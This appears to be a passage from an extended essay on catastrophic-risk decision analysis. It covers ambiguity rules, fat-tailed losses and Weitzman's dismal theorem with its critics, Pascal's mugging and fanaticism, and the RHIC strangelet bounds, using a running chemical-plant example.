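Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, raises a more basic objection to every rule for ambiguity by arguing that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he says that people behave as if they had a probability for everything. A New Yorker may insist that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but still takes the train to work. Like the commuter, officials can't avoid choosing, because leaving a hazard unregulated is also a decision.

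Phillips-Robins also cites the Dutch book argument. If a person's bets don't follow the laws of probability, an opponent can combine them so that the person loses money whatever happens. The argument assumes that the person will take one side of any bet. Someone who thinks the probability of an accident is between 0.2% and 10% could pay up to 0.2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the accident happens, sell the same ticket for 10 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. No opponent could then guarantee a profit. Phillips-Robins grants that many people find the assumption far-fetched, and relies more on the point that people can't refuse to choose in real decisions.

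Sunstein answers that a choice may reveal a probability without giving any reason to trust it. An observer could calculate probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Sunstein also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who remarks that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

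Friedman's point is correct but incomplete. Managers who buy the system are acting as if the probability is above 2%, whatever rule they followed. Every rule likewise implies a probability for the plant, which the following table gives along with the highest price at which the managers would buy.

| Rule | Implied probability | Highest yearly price |
|---|---|---|
| Worst estimate | 10% | $100 million |
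| Smooth ambiguity, with equal weights and squared losses | 7.0% | $70 million |
| Minimax regret | 5.1% | $51 million |
| Average of the three experts | 3.7% | $37 million |
| Middle expert | 1% | $10 million |
| Worth its cost on every estimate | 0.2% | $2 million |

At $20 million, averaging the experts' estimates leads managers to the same decision as any of the first three rules, so the theoretical dispute doesn't affect this purchase. It would matter for a $60 million system with the same performance, which managers would buy under the first two rules and reject under the rest. It would also matter if they trusted only the middle expert, but then they would be claiming to know which expert is right.

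The Bayesian position is more persuasive when the managers have some reason to weight one estimate more than another. Ignoring that information, as the worst-case rule and minimax regret do, can't improve the decision. When they have no such reason, the usual advice is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which Sunstein calls arbitrary. At the plant, for example, if every probability between 0.2% and 10% is equally likely, the average is 5.1%, the same figure that minimax regret implies. But the managers could just as well treat equal ratios as equally likely, so that the true figure is as likely to fall between 0.2% and 0.4% as between 5% and 10%. The average is then about 2.5%. A system that cost $30 million a year would be worth buying on the first assumption but not on the second.

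## What if the harm has no upper limit?

So far we have assumed that the loss from an accident at the plant would be $2 billion, or an average of a few possible amounts. For some hazards, nobody can name a largest possible loss. Small chances of ever larger losses may then add so much to the average that it has no finite value.

### When the average is infinite

Suppose every accident costs at least $200 million, which is the smallest loss, m, and the chance that it costs more than x is

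P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a.

The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. If a is 1, one accident in ten costs more than $2 billion and one in a hundred costs more than $20 billion. If a is 0.5, about one in three costs more than $2 billion and one in ten more than $20 billion.

The average loss is m plus the area under this curve beyond m, which equals a × m / (a − 1) when a is above 1 and is infinite when a is 1 or less. When a = 1, for example, half of all accidents cost between $200 million and $400 million, a quarter cost between $400 million and $800 million, and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before it and twice as costly, so every band adds the same amount to the average, about $140 million. Since there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite.

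No real accident has an infinite cost, so an analyst may set a cap and count any larger loss as equal to the cap. The average loss is then m × (1 + ln(cap/m)) when a is 1, and m × (2√(cap/m) − 1) when a is 0.5. The last column of the table gives the resulting break-even probability for the protective system.

| Exponent a | Average loss with a cap of 1,000m ($200 billion) | Average loss with a cap of 1,000,000m ($200 trillion) | Break-even probability at the two caps |
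|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.9m ($590 million) | 3.0m ($600 million) | 6.8% and 6.7% |
| 1 | 7.9m ($1.6 billion) | 14.8m ($3.0 billion) | 2.5% and 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 62m ($12 billion) | 2,000m ($400 billion) | 0.32% and 0.01% |

Raising the cap on harm a thousandfold has little effect if the exponent is 1.5. If the exponent is 1, the average harm less than doubles and none of the three experts changes their decision, even though the average would be infinite without a cap. If the exponent is 0.5, the average rises 32-fold, and the expert who puts the probability of the hazard at 0.2% switches from rejecting the system to buying it.

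### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that a real hazard has a tail like this is about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) calls a tail fat if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially. The power law above has a fat tail, while the normal distribution and any distribution with a largest possible value have thin ones. A distribution with a fat tail can have a finite average, as the power law does when a is 1.5.

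Weitzman combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He estimated about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. Warming may also release carbon from thawing soils, so he assumed a 5% chance that the total warming exceeds 10°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they now look high, since the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range of climate sensitivity at 2 to 5°C. But his theorem depends on how little anyone can learn about extremes from a limited record, not on these values.

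The derivation starts with how much people value consumption. Let people today consume 1 unit, and let people about two centuries from now consume C, after subtracting all damage from climate change. Their well-being is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η).

η (eta) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is the same at every level of consumption, which economists call constant relative risk aversion. When consumption is C, an extra unit is worth C^(−η). With η equal to 2, the value Weitzman uses in his examples, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them.

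Next comes the price of protection. The most that people today would give up for one extra unit that is sure to reach the future is

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where E is the average over all possible futures, β discounts the future and Y is the logarithm of C, which measures growth. If growth follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this works out as

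E[M] = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

The result is finite for every s but rises very fast as s increases. With η equal to 2, no discounting and zero average growth, it is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 66 million when s is 3.

But nobody knows s. Weitzman assumes that people start by giving each possible value a weight proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means stronger prior knowledge, and then update these weights on n observations. Averaging the normal distribution over s, using the updated weights, produces a Student-t distribution. This distribution is almost normal in the middle, but far from the middle the probability of a growth rate Y falls only as a power law, |Y|^(−(n+k)).

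As Y falls, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially, as e^(η|Y|), while the probability shrinks only as a power of |Y|. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. With η equal to 2 and n + k equal to 10, the product of value and probability shrinks until consumption is about 0.7% of today's level, then grows without limit as consumption falls further. More observations move this turning point to a lower level of consumption but never remove it.

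Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. He proved it for many starting distributions besides the normal, and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero. He thought the treatment of extreme outcomes could matter more than the choice of a discount rate for climate damage, which had been economists' main subject of debate.

### A floor under consumption

In that numerical example, the infinity comes entirely from futures in which people consume less than 1/150 of what they do now. They would be dead long before that. Weitzman therefore sets a floor, D, below which consumption counts as death. He ties it to a number, λ (lambda), that resembles the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which a society trades consumption against the chance of its own end. With λ equal to 100, people would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance.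 When η is 2, the floor is

D = 1 / (1 + λ).

Ordinary values of a statistical life are very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, which puts the floor at about 1% of current consumption. Weitzman thinks λ for a whole civilization, or for life on Earth, is presumably much larger. A λ of 1,000 lowers the floor to 0.1%. He has no way to measure λ, and wage data can't be used to estimate it because they come from small risks to individuals.

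Under the same formula, a society would give up at most λq / (1 + λq) of its consumption to remove a probability q of its own end.

| Probability of the end, q | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Weitzman himself gives the 83% figure. The floor makes the answer finite, but it can still range from a third of all consumption to nearly all of it, depending on a parameter that nobody has estimated.

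The formal version of the theorem describes what happens as λ grows. Enough data will bring the price of future consumption to its true value if λ is fixed, but however much data there is, a large enough λ will push the price as high as one likes. An analyst who chooses a floor gets a finite answer, but a critic can get a larger one by choosing a lower floor.

A second assumption, the formula for damage, matters just as much at the extremes. Most climate-economy models multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + γT²), where T is the warming and γ sets the scale of the damage. Weitzman thought e^(−γT²) more reasonable at high temperatures. If both formulas give a 3% loss at 3°C, the first gives losses of 26% at 10°C, 58% at 20°C and 76% at 30°C, while the second gives 29%, 74% and 95%. Nobody has evidence from such temperatures to choose between them. It is hard to believe that a world 10°C hotter would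 keep more than 70% of its consumption, as both formulas imply.

### Does an infinite price justify infinite spending?

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorts the objections to the theorem into three groups. Some critics say an infinite price is irrelevant to policy, some deny that the tail is fat, and some reject the utility function.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that the best amount to spend on protection is finite wherever Weitzman's price applies. Weitzman's result gives the value of the first tiny unit that people set aside, and the value of further units falls quickly.

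Suppose people will have as much to consume in the future as they do now, except for a probability q that they will have nothing. Whatever they set aside now is sure to reach the future. The first unit they set aside is infinitely valuable, however small q is. But once they have set aside an amount a, they will have at least a to consume, and with η equal to 2 an extra unit in the worst case is worth 1/a², which is large but finite. Without discounting, they should set aside about 13% of their current consumption if q is 1%, 2.9% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 0.6% if it is 1 in a million.

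Millner accepts this mathematics but doubts that anybody can send consumption to a ruined future with certainty. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. In his version, spending changes the chance of extreme warming. If the probability density of a warming T falls as T^(−g), and consumption falls as T^(−γ), expected well-being is finite only when

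g > 1 + γ × (η − 1).

In a common damage formula, γ is 2, and in a well-known model of climate sensitivity, g is 2. With these values, expected well-being is infinitely bad if η is 1.5 or more. If cutting emissions can raise g past the threshold, people should spend at least enough to do so. If no amount of spending can do that, expected well-being remains infinitely bad.

Horowitz and Lange show that the theorem alone doesn't require a society to spend everything it has. They add that analysts must consider how the returns to protection vary with the value of an extra unit of consumption. Protection that works only in mild futures does little against the worst outcomes. *Tail Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013) proposes a related measure of how well an investment insures against catastrophe by yielding returns even in the worst circumstances.

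### Is the tail really that fat?

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the standard climate-economy models, accepts that the choice of distribution matters. But he concludes in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem's conditions exclude many uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) sets out a simpler version. If the probability density of very low consumption c falls as c^k, expected well-being is finite when η is below k + 2, and the average value of an extra unit is finite when η is below k + 1. A fat tail therefore makes these values infinite only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Weitzman gets his result for every η above zero because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total ruin far more likely.

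Nordhaus then looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, and by more than half in about 1%. He fitted a power law to these declines and estimated an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for the very worst collapses. He calculated that an exponent of 3 would give an infinite result only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

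That threshold appears to be one too high. Nordhaus derived his condition for the exponent of the density, but he estimated the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is larger by one. With that correction, the average value of an extra unit is infinite whenever η is at least as large as the estimated exponent. If η is 2, the average is still finite for the full sample. For the worst collapses, the estimated exponent is 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, which is too close to 2 to show whether the average is finite. Nordhaus notes that his method understates the standard error and that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Other countries could trade with Liberia and send it aid, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed.

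Nordhaus's other approach is to look for an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice shows temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so simply comparing the two overstates how much warming the gas causes. He therefore treats the resulting figure of about 11°C as an upper limit and suggests ignoring values above about 12°C.

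Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that an upper limit on warming would not put a limit on the harm, because the damage at 12°C is itself almost unknown. He also rejects the idea that people could wait to see how bad things get and then correct course, because about a fifth of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 1,000 years.

### Should ruin count as infinitely bad?

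The third group of critics objects to the utility function. If η is above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under this utility function, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 billion, or far smaller. Societies would not pay at such odds, and few people think they should.

Weitzman's floor avoids this absurdity. With λ equal to 1,000, removing a 1 in 10 billion chance of the end is worth one ten-millionth of consumption, or $10 million if the world consumes $100 trillion a year. Nordhaus's example is therefore an objection to the theorem without a floor, but not to Weitzman's claim that everything depends on where the floor is. Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses constant relative risk aversion in all his models. Nordhaus's results therefore also depend on a function that may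 fail at extremes.

The economist Robert Pindyck put a limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption, which makes every answer finite. Millner reports that, depending on the limit, people may then prefer a fat-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one. This is because the limit makes all the worst outcomes count about the same, so a fat-tailed distribution can be better than one that makes less extreme but still terrible outcomes more likely. Pindyck also argued that large spending can be justified without a fat tail. Weitzman's 83% example supports him, because a 1 in 200 chance of a single catastrophe, with no harm otherwise, has a thin tail by Weitzman's definition.

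Millner considers the objection to the utility function the only one that succeeds. He suggests a function in which zero consumption is very bad but not infinitely so:

U(c) = ζ × (ν + c/η)^(1−η).

The constant ζ only sets the scale, and any positive ν keeps the value at zero consumption finite. For one very fat-tailed distribution of growth, Millner finds that the price of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. He also cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which shows that when utility has limits, altering outcomes whose total probability is small enough cannot change a preference for one policy over another. Millner concludes that if utility has a limit, even an enormous one, the dismal theorem no longer matters for choosing policies.

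Chichilnisky's theorem guarantees that some probability is small enough to ignore, but it doesn't specify how small. On Weitzman's formula, removing a 1 in a million chance that civilization ends is worth 0.1% of consumption if λ is 1,000, and half of all consumption if λ is a million. Both amounts are finite, though a government could safely neglect the risk only if λ is 1,000.

Millner himself shows that limits on each person's utility may not limit the total, because a few people with an extreme fear of ruin can make the sum over everyone infinite. In one version of his example, social welfare becomes infinitely bad once consumption falls to about 27% of today's level, although no individual regards even zero consumption as infinitely bad. He admits that this requires assuming there is no upper limit on how risk-averse people can be, which nobody has to accept. He also points out that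 a world with almost no consumption would have far fewer people, while the usual formulas include only the average well-being of the survivors.

Weitzman's critics are right that the infinite expected loss comes from applying a convenient formula to levels of consumption at which nobody could live. But removing the infinity doesn't establish how large the finite loss should be, and on that point Weitzman's argument holds. The size of the limit on harm matters in practice when the limit multiplied by the probability is comparable to the cost of the measure, so it matters for a 1 in 200 chance of ruin and much less for a 1 in 10 billion chance. Even a finite limit can be enormous, which raises a separate question about very small probabilities.

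### Infinite with the measure and without it

When the expected loss is infinite both with and without a safety measure, comparing the two can't show whether the measure is worth its cost. At the chemical plant, with an exponent of 1 and no cap, the expected loss without the protective system is infinite. With the system, it is half of infinity plus $20 million, which is also infinite, so the difference between the two is undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe a similar problem for people who want to do the most good over all time. If the future might be infinite, every option may have an infinite or undefined expected value, and comparing these values can't show that any option is better than another.

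One way to compare such options is to calculate the loss under each up to some cap, then raise the cap and see whether one option's loss stays smaller from some point on. Economists call this an overtaking criterion, and Millner uses it for the case in which well-being is infinitely bad under every policy. On this test, the protective system is better than doing nothing, because its benefit exceeds its cost at every cap above a certain level. But so is nearly any measure that removes a fixed share of the probability, however small.

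Suppose a gadget that looks useless costs $20 million a year and removes 1% of a 1% hazard. With an exponent of 0.5, it is worth its cost if the managers count losses up to a cap of about $50 trillion. With an exponent of 1, the cap in dollars would need more than 400 digits. Without a cap, the expected loss is infinite in both cases, so the managers can't use that fact alone to decide whether to buy the gadget.

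The value of a measure depends on how it changes the tail. Suppose the managers could either halve the chance of an accident or limit the cost of any accident to $20 billion by storing much less of the dangerous chemical. With the exponent still at 1, the two options would prevent the following average harm for each accident that would otherwise happen.

| Largest loss counted | Halving the chance | Limiting the stock |
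|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0.79 billion | $0.46 billion |
| $1.8 trillion | $1.01 billion | $0.90 billion |
| $200 trillion | $1.48 billion | $1.84 billion |

Limiting the stock leaves an average loss of $1.1 billion per accident, however high the cap on losses. Halving the chance of an accident leaves an infinite average loss if there is no cap. The stock limit therefore prevents more harm when the cap is above about $5.4 trillion, and its advantage grows without limit as the cap rises. But even if an accident killed all 150,000 people living near the plant, the deaths would be valued at only $1.8 trillion. With losses capped at that amount, halving the chance prevents slightly more harm. Managers who assumed unlimited losses would choose the stock limit because of accidents that can't happen.

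With an exponent of 0.5, the stock limit is better once the calculation includes losses above about $76 billion. The managers then don't need to know the exact cap, because the stock limit is better at $1.8 trillion and at any higher cap.

A measure's benefit can also be finite when the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus mentions asteroids so large that no policy could stop them. These may account for most of the expected loss, but they don't affect the choice between policies. Suppose the protective system, with an exponent of 1, halves the chance of accidents that cost less than $20 billion but doesn't change the chance of larger ones. It then prevents about $460 million of harm per accident, and the break-even probability is 4.3% whether the cap is $200 billion or $200 trillion.

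### Bounding the harm and testing the bound

Physical bounds on the harm include the number of people within reach of the plant and the amount of chemical on the site, since an accident can't release more than the plant holds. If the managers use the $1.8 trillion cap and an exponent of 1, the average loss is about $2 billion and the break-even probability is 2%, the same as in the original example. With an exponent of 0.5, the average loss is about $38 billion and the break-even probability is about 0.1%, so all three experts would buy the system.

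Time can provide a bound as well. Millner gives a simple formula for the warming at time t after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide:

T(t) = S × (1 − e^(−K√t/S)).

However high the climate sensitivity is, warming by time t can't exceed K√t, where K reflects how fast the oceans take up heat. This is because a more sensitive climate takes much longer to reach its final temperature. If K√t is 5°C at some date, a sensitivity of 10°C gives 3.9°C of warming by then, and a sensitivity of 20°C gives only 4.4°C. This limits the harm by a given date but not the eventual harm, since K√t keeps rising. Consumption could also collapse at a temperature below the limit.

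For other hazards, existing knowledge makes extreme outcomes less plausible without ruling them out. Weitzman worries less about asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know something about asteroid orbits and how often asteroids have hit the Earth. He is also less worried about genetically modified crops, since countless mutations have already occurred in nature and few have taken over. He admits these comparisons may be little more than intuition.

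A law that caps the plant's liability at $1 billion limits what the owners pay but not the total harm, and the neighbours bear the rest. An accident could also be worse than the largest on record, particularly if the plant is bigger than earlier ones.

Where the bound remains uncertain, Nordhaus suggests varying it and checking whether the decision changes. His example is a building code for earthquakes. An analysis that ignores earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. The analyst then repeats the analysis with once-in-1,000-years earthquakes included, then once-in-10,000-years ones, and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes are irrelevant. If it rises but settles, they matter and the analysis has to include them. If it goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, the code depends entirely on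 the rarest earthquake the analyst chose to include.

The plant's managers can also calculate the cap at which each expert's verdict changes, using a break-even analysis with the cap as the unknown. The protective system in this example works equally well against accidents of every size.

| Yearly probability of an accident | Smallest cap that justifies the system, exponent 1 | Smallest cap that justifies the system, exponent 0.5 |
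|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | over 10^51 dollars | $510 billion |
| 1% | $36 quadrillion | $22 billion |
| 10% | $540 million | $450 million |

An expert who believes in a 1% hazard and an exponent of 1 should buy the system only if an accident could cost more than $36 quadrillion. That is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, so the expert can reject the system without settling the cap. With an exponent of 0.5, the same expert should buy it if an accident could cost more than $22 billion. That is a little over 1% of the cost of killing everyone nearby, so the exact cap doesn't matter in this case either.

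The exponent matters more than the cap in this example, but it is hard to estimate because the largest accidents are so rare. The managers should therefore repeat the test with several exponents. Computer simulations can also go wrong because they miss the largest accidents. With an exponent of 1 and a cap of $200 trillion, nearly half of the average comes from the part of losses above $200 billion, but only one accident in 1,000 is that large. A simulation of 100 accidents would probably include none of them, so its average would look stable but be far too low. Weitzman advises analysts to simulate many more of the worst cases than chance would produce, and then weight the results by their probabilities.

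## Should a tiny chance of an enormous harm decide the matter?

A cap on the loss keeps the expected loss finite, but the cap can be so high that a tiny chance of the worst outcome outweighs everything else. The break-even probability approaches zero as the loss grows. So under the expected-loss rule, a large enough harm can justify any finite cost, however unlikely the harm is and however little the measure reduces it.

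The plant's protective system costs $20 million a year. At $12 million per death, the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive would be a loss of $96 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in 5 billion would be worth about the same $20 million. Analysts who also count future generations get a larger loss, so an even smaller reduction would justify the same spending. Nobody can detect a change that small, yet the measure would compete for money with fire doors and relief valves.

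### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days. He is almost certainly lying, but if you think there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, his offer is worth 100 happy days on average. That is more than most people would want in return for the money, and he can promise even more days if you still refuse.

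Someone asking for a safety budget could make the expected loss look larger by describing a bigger disaster. One defence is to treat bigger claims as less believable. If a disaster ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely, exaggerating lowers the expected loss. This is often reasonable, but the probability won't necessarily fall fast enough.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Any rule that allows refusing the stranger has awkward results in other cases, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on.

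| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the years of life by ten and cuts the probability of getting them by a thousandth, so each one looks good. But someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

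The same chain of comparisons can be made for harms. A 99.9% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, a 99.8% chance of a hundred deaths seems worse still, and so on. By the end of the chain, it follows that people should let one person die to avoid a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of an unimaginable number of deaths.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every rule for ranking risks must have one of three faults. A *reckless* rule requires people to accept any certain sacrifice, however large, to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently great harm. A *timid* rule at some point lets a harm grow without limit in return for a slightly lower chance of it. A *non-transitive* rule allows A to be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. If a rule is transitive and not timid, every step in some chain like the devil's is an improvement, so the end of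 the chain must be better than the beginning, which makes the rule reckless.

People whose preferences run in a circle would pay a little for each of several exchanges and end up with what they started with. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think their argument is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously. Most of the debate is about the other two faults.

### Accepting the conclusion

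Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many happy lives possible. He thinks funding the research is better, however small the chance. He admits this feels wrong but distrusts such feelings, because people judge small probabilities poorly. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million, and many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

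His main argument is that the alternatives are worse. Suppose that saving a thousand people for certain is better than a one in a billion chance of saving any number, however large. If some such gamble is still better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the number of lives in both options by a thousand reverses the choice, although nothing else has changed. If no such gamble is better than even a tiny certain benefit, then the ranking must be absurdly sensitive to probability. Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there will be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

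Another of his arguments concerns facts that the choice can't affect, such as how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who cares about the total value of everything that ever happens has to add the uncertain value of those lives to both options. If that value is uncertain enough, the long shot has at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some totals. The long shot is then better under stochastic dominance, a very weak principle. People who reject fanaticism would therefore have to choose the long shot now, even though they know that learning what happened in the Indus Valley, whatever it was, would make them switch to the safe option.

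This argument is less decisive than it looks. It relies on three principles: stochastic dominance, that people shouldn't make choices they know they would reverse, and that adding the same known amount to both options shouldn't change which is better. Kosonen argues that the first two imply that fanaticism is false. If so, the three principles can't all be right, so they can't establish fanaticism. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) defends a related argument against later objections.

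Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person can construct a gamble that is better than any prize it offers. The first prize is large enough that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some sure thing. The second is large enough that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, and so on without end. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than any single prize, so winners would always give up their prize to play again. In a story by Kosonen, Pascal lets Satan torture everyone on Earth for fifty years at a time, up to 20 million times, for a practically non-existent chance of a vast paradise, because the expected value is excellent each time.

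### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, because people who always choose the option with the best average outcome can end up poor and close to death for the sake of prizes they will almost certainly never win. He also argues that a person lives only once and can't repeat a gamble often enough for the average to matter. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their good and bad luck can average out. This is a good reply for a government that pays for thousands of ordinary safety measures, but it is weaker for extinction, which can happen only once.

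The rule fails when small risks add up. Suppose a million companies each run an activity with a one in a million chance of causing a disaster this year, and the activities are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If the threshold is slightly above one in a million, every company may ignore its own risk, but a regulator who decides for all of them must take the 63% chance into account.

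A single hazard can be split up too. The lowest estimate for the chemical plant, 0.2% a year, is about 1 in 4.4 million an hour. Managers could also divide the accident by wind direction, time of day and the valve that fails until every version fell below the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that whether a possibility is improbable enough to ignore always depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

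Beckstead and Thomas describe a partial repair, which they call tail discounting. Managers rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore the worst ones only if their combined probability is below the threshold. Describing the accident in more detail then makes no difference, but dividing the risk among companies or hours still does. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of killing everybody would also matter less than a chance just above it of killing one person. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise versions of the rule, including this one, lead either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

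Kosonen shows that people who ignore small probabilities are also open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off whatever happens. Suppose the plant's managers ignore any probability below 1 in a million. A dangerous shipment has a 1 in 10 chance of arriving and would bring a 2 in a million chance of the $2 billion accident. The managers have a contract to buy full protection for $1,000 if the shipment comes. The overall chance of an accident is 1 in 5 million, so they ignore it and pay $1 to cancel the contract. If the shipment then arrives, the chance is above their threshold and they buy the same protection for $1,000. Whether or not it arrives, they have wasted $1. They could avoid this by refusing to buy the protection later, but then they would leave in place a risk they think is worth removing.

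Regulators do use thresholds, often called *de minimis* levels, but for a narrower purpose. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes the British standard for disposing of solid radioactive waste. The yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed group had to be below 1 in 100,000, and operators had to keep looking for improvements until it was below 1 in a million. Such a group usually numbers from a few people to a few hundred, and the events would typically kill fewer than ten. If everyone on Earth faced a yearly risk of 1 in a million, the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000 a year.

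### Limiting how bad a harm can be

Decision-makers can also avoid recklessness by capping how bad they consider any outcome to be. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already imply such a cap. But a cap can lead them to risk everyone's death to avoid a smaller disaster. Suppose a government scores the badness of n deaths as n / (n + 1 billion), so that no disaster can score more than 1. A billion deaths score 0.5, and 8 billion score 0.89. A 50% chance of killing all 8 billion people then scores 0.44, so the government would choose that gamble over the certain death of 1 billion. Beckstead and Thomas find this appetite for risk in the face of terrible outcomes especially implausible.

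If the limit were much higher, 8 billion deaths would count as almost exactly eight times as bad as 1 billion. But a small chance of killing everyone alive would count for almost as much as it does under the ordinary expected-loss rule, and the limit would affect only imaginary harms to far larger populations.

A limit can also make a decision depend on unrelated events. If enough terrible things have happened in distant galaxies, the total is already close to the limit, and a new disaster on Earth would hardly count. Kosonen adds that, if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, a limit can lead people to choose options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

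People who are unsure which rule is right might average over the rules by treating them like uncertain outcomes and calculating an expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads back to recklessness. Even slight trust in a reckless rule is enough, because the values it assigns have no limit and eventually outweigh those of the other rules.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can do without decision theory and may sometimes violate it without being irrational. That is a sensible response to the devil's last ticket, but it is less useful to an official, who needs to know how small a probability has to be before the calculation should be set aside.

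### The bounds for the RHIC collider

This question came up before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of strange matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical arguments against this. Two groups, one including Wit Busza and the other Arnon Dar, also used observations to calculate upper bounds on the probability. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years, and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

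Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied these bounds by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Bound | Largest probability over ten years | Expected deaths at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are bounds, and Kent stresses that the true probability may well be zero. But if a bound alone is supposed to be reassuring, people should be willing to go ahead even if the true probability equals it. He thinks nobody would have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A member of Dar's group called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, although analysts of ordinary hazards routinely do this.

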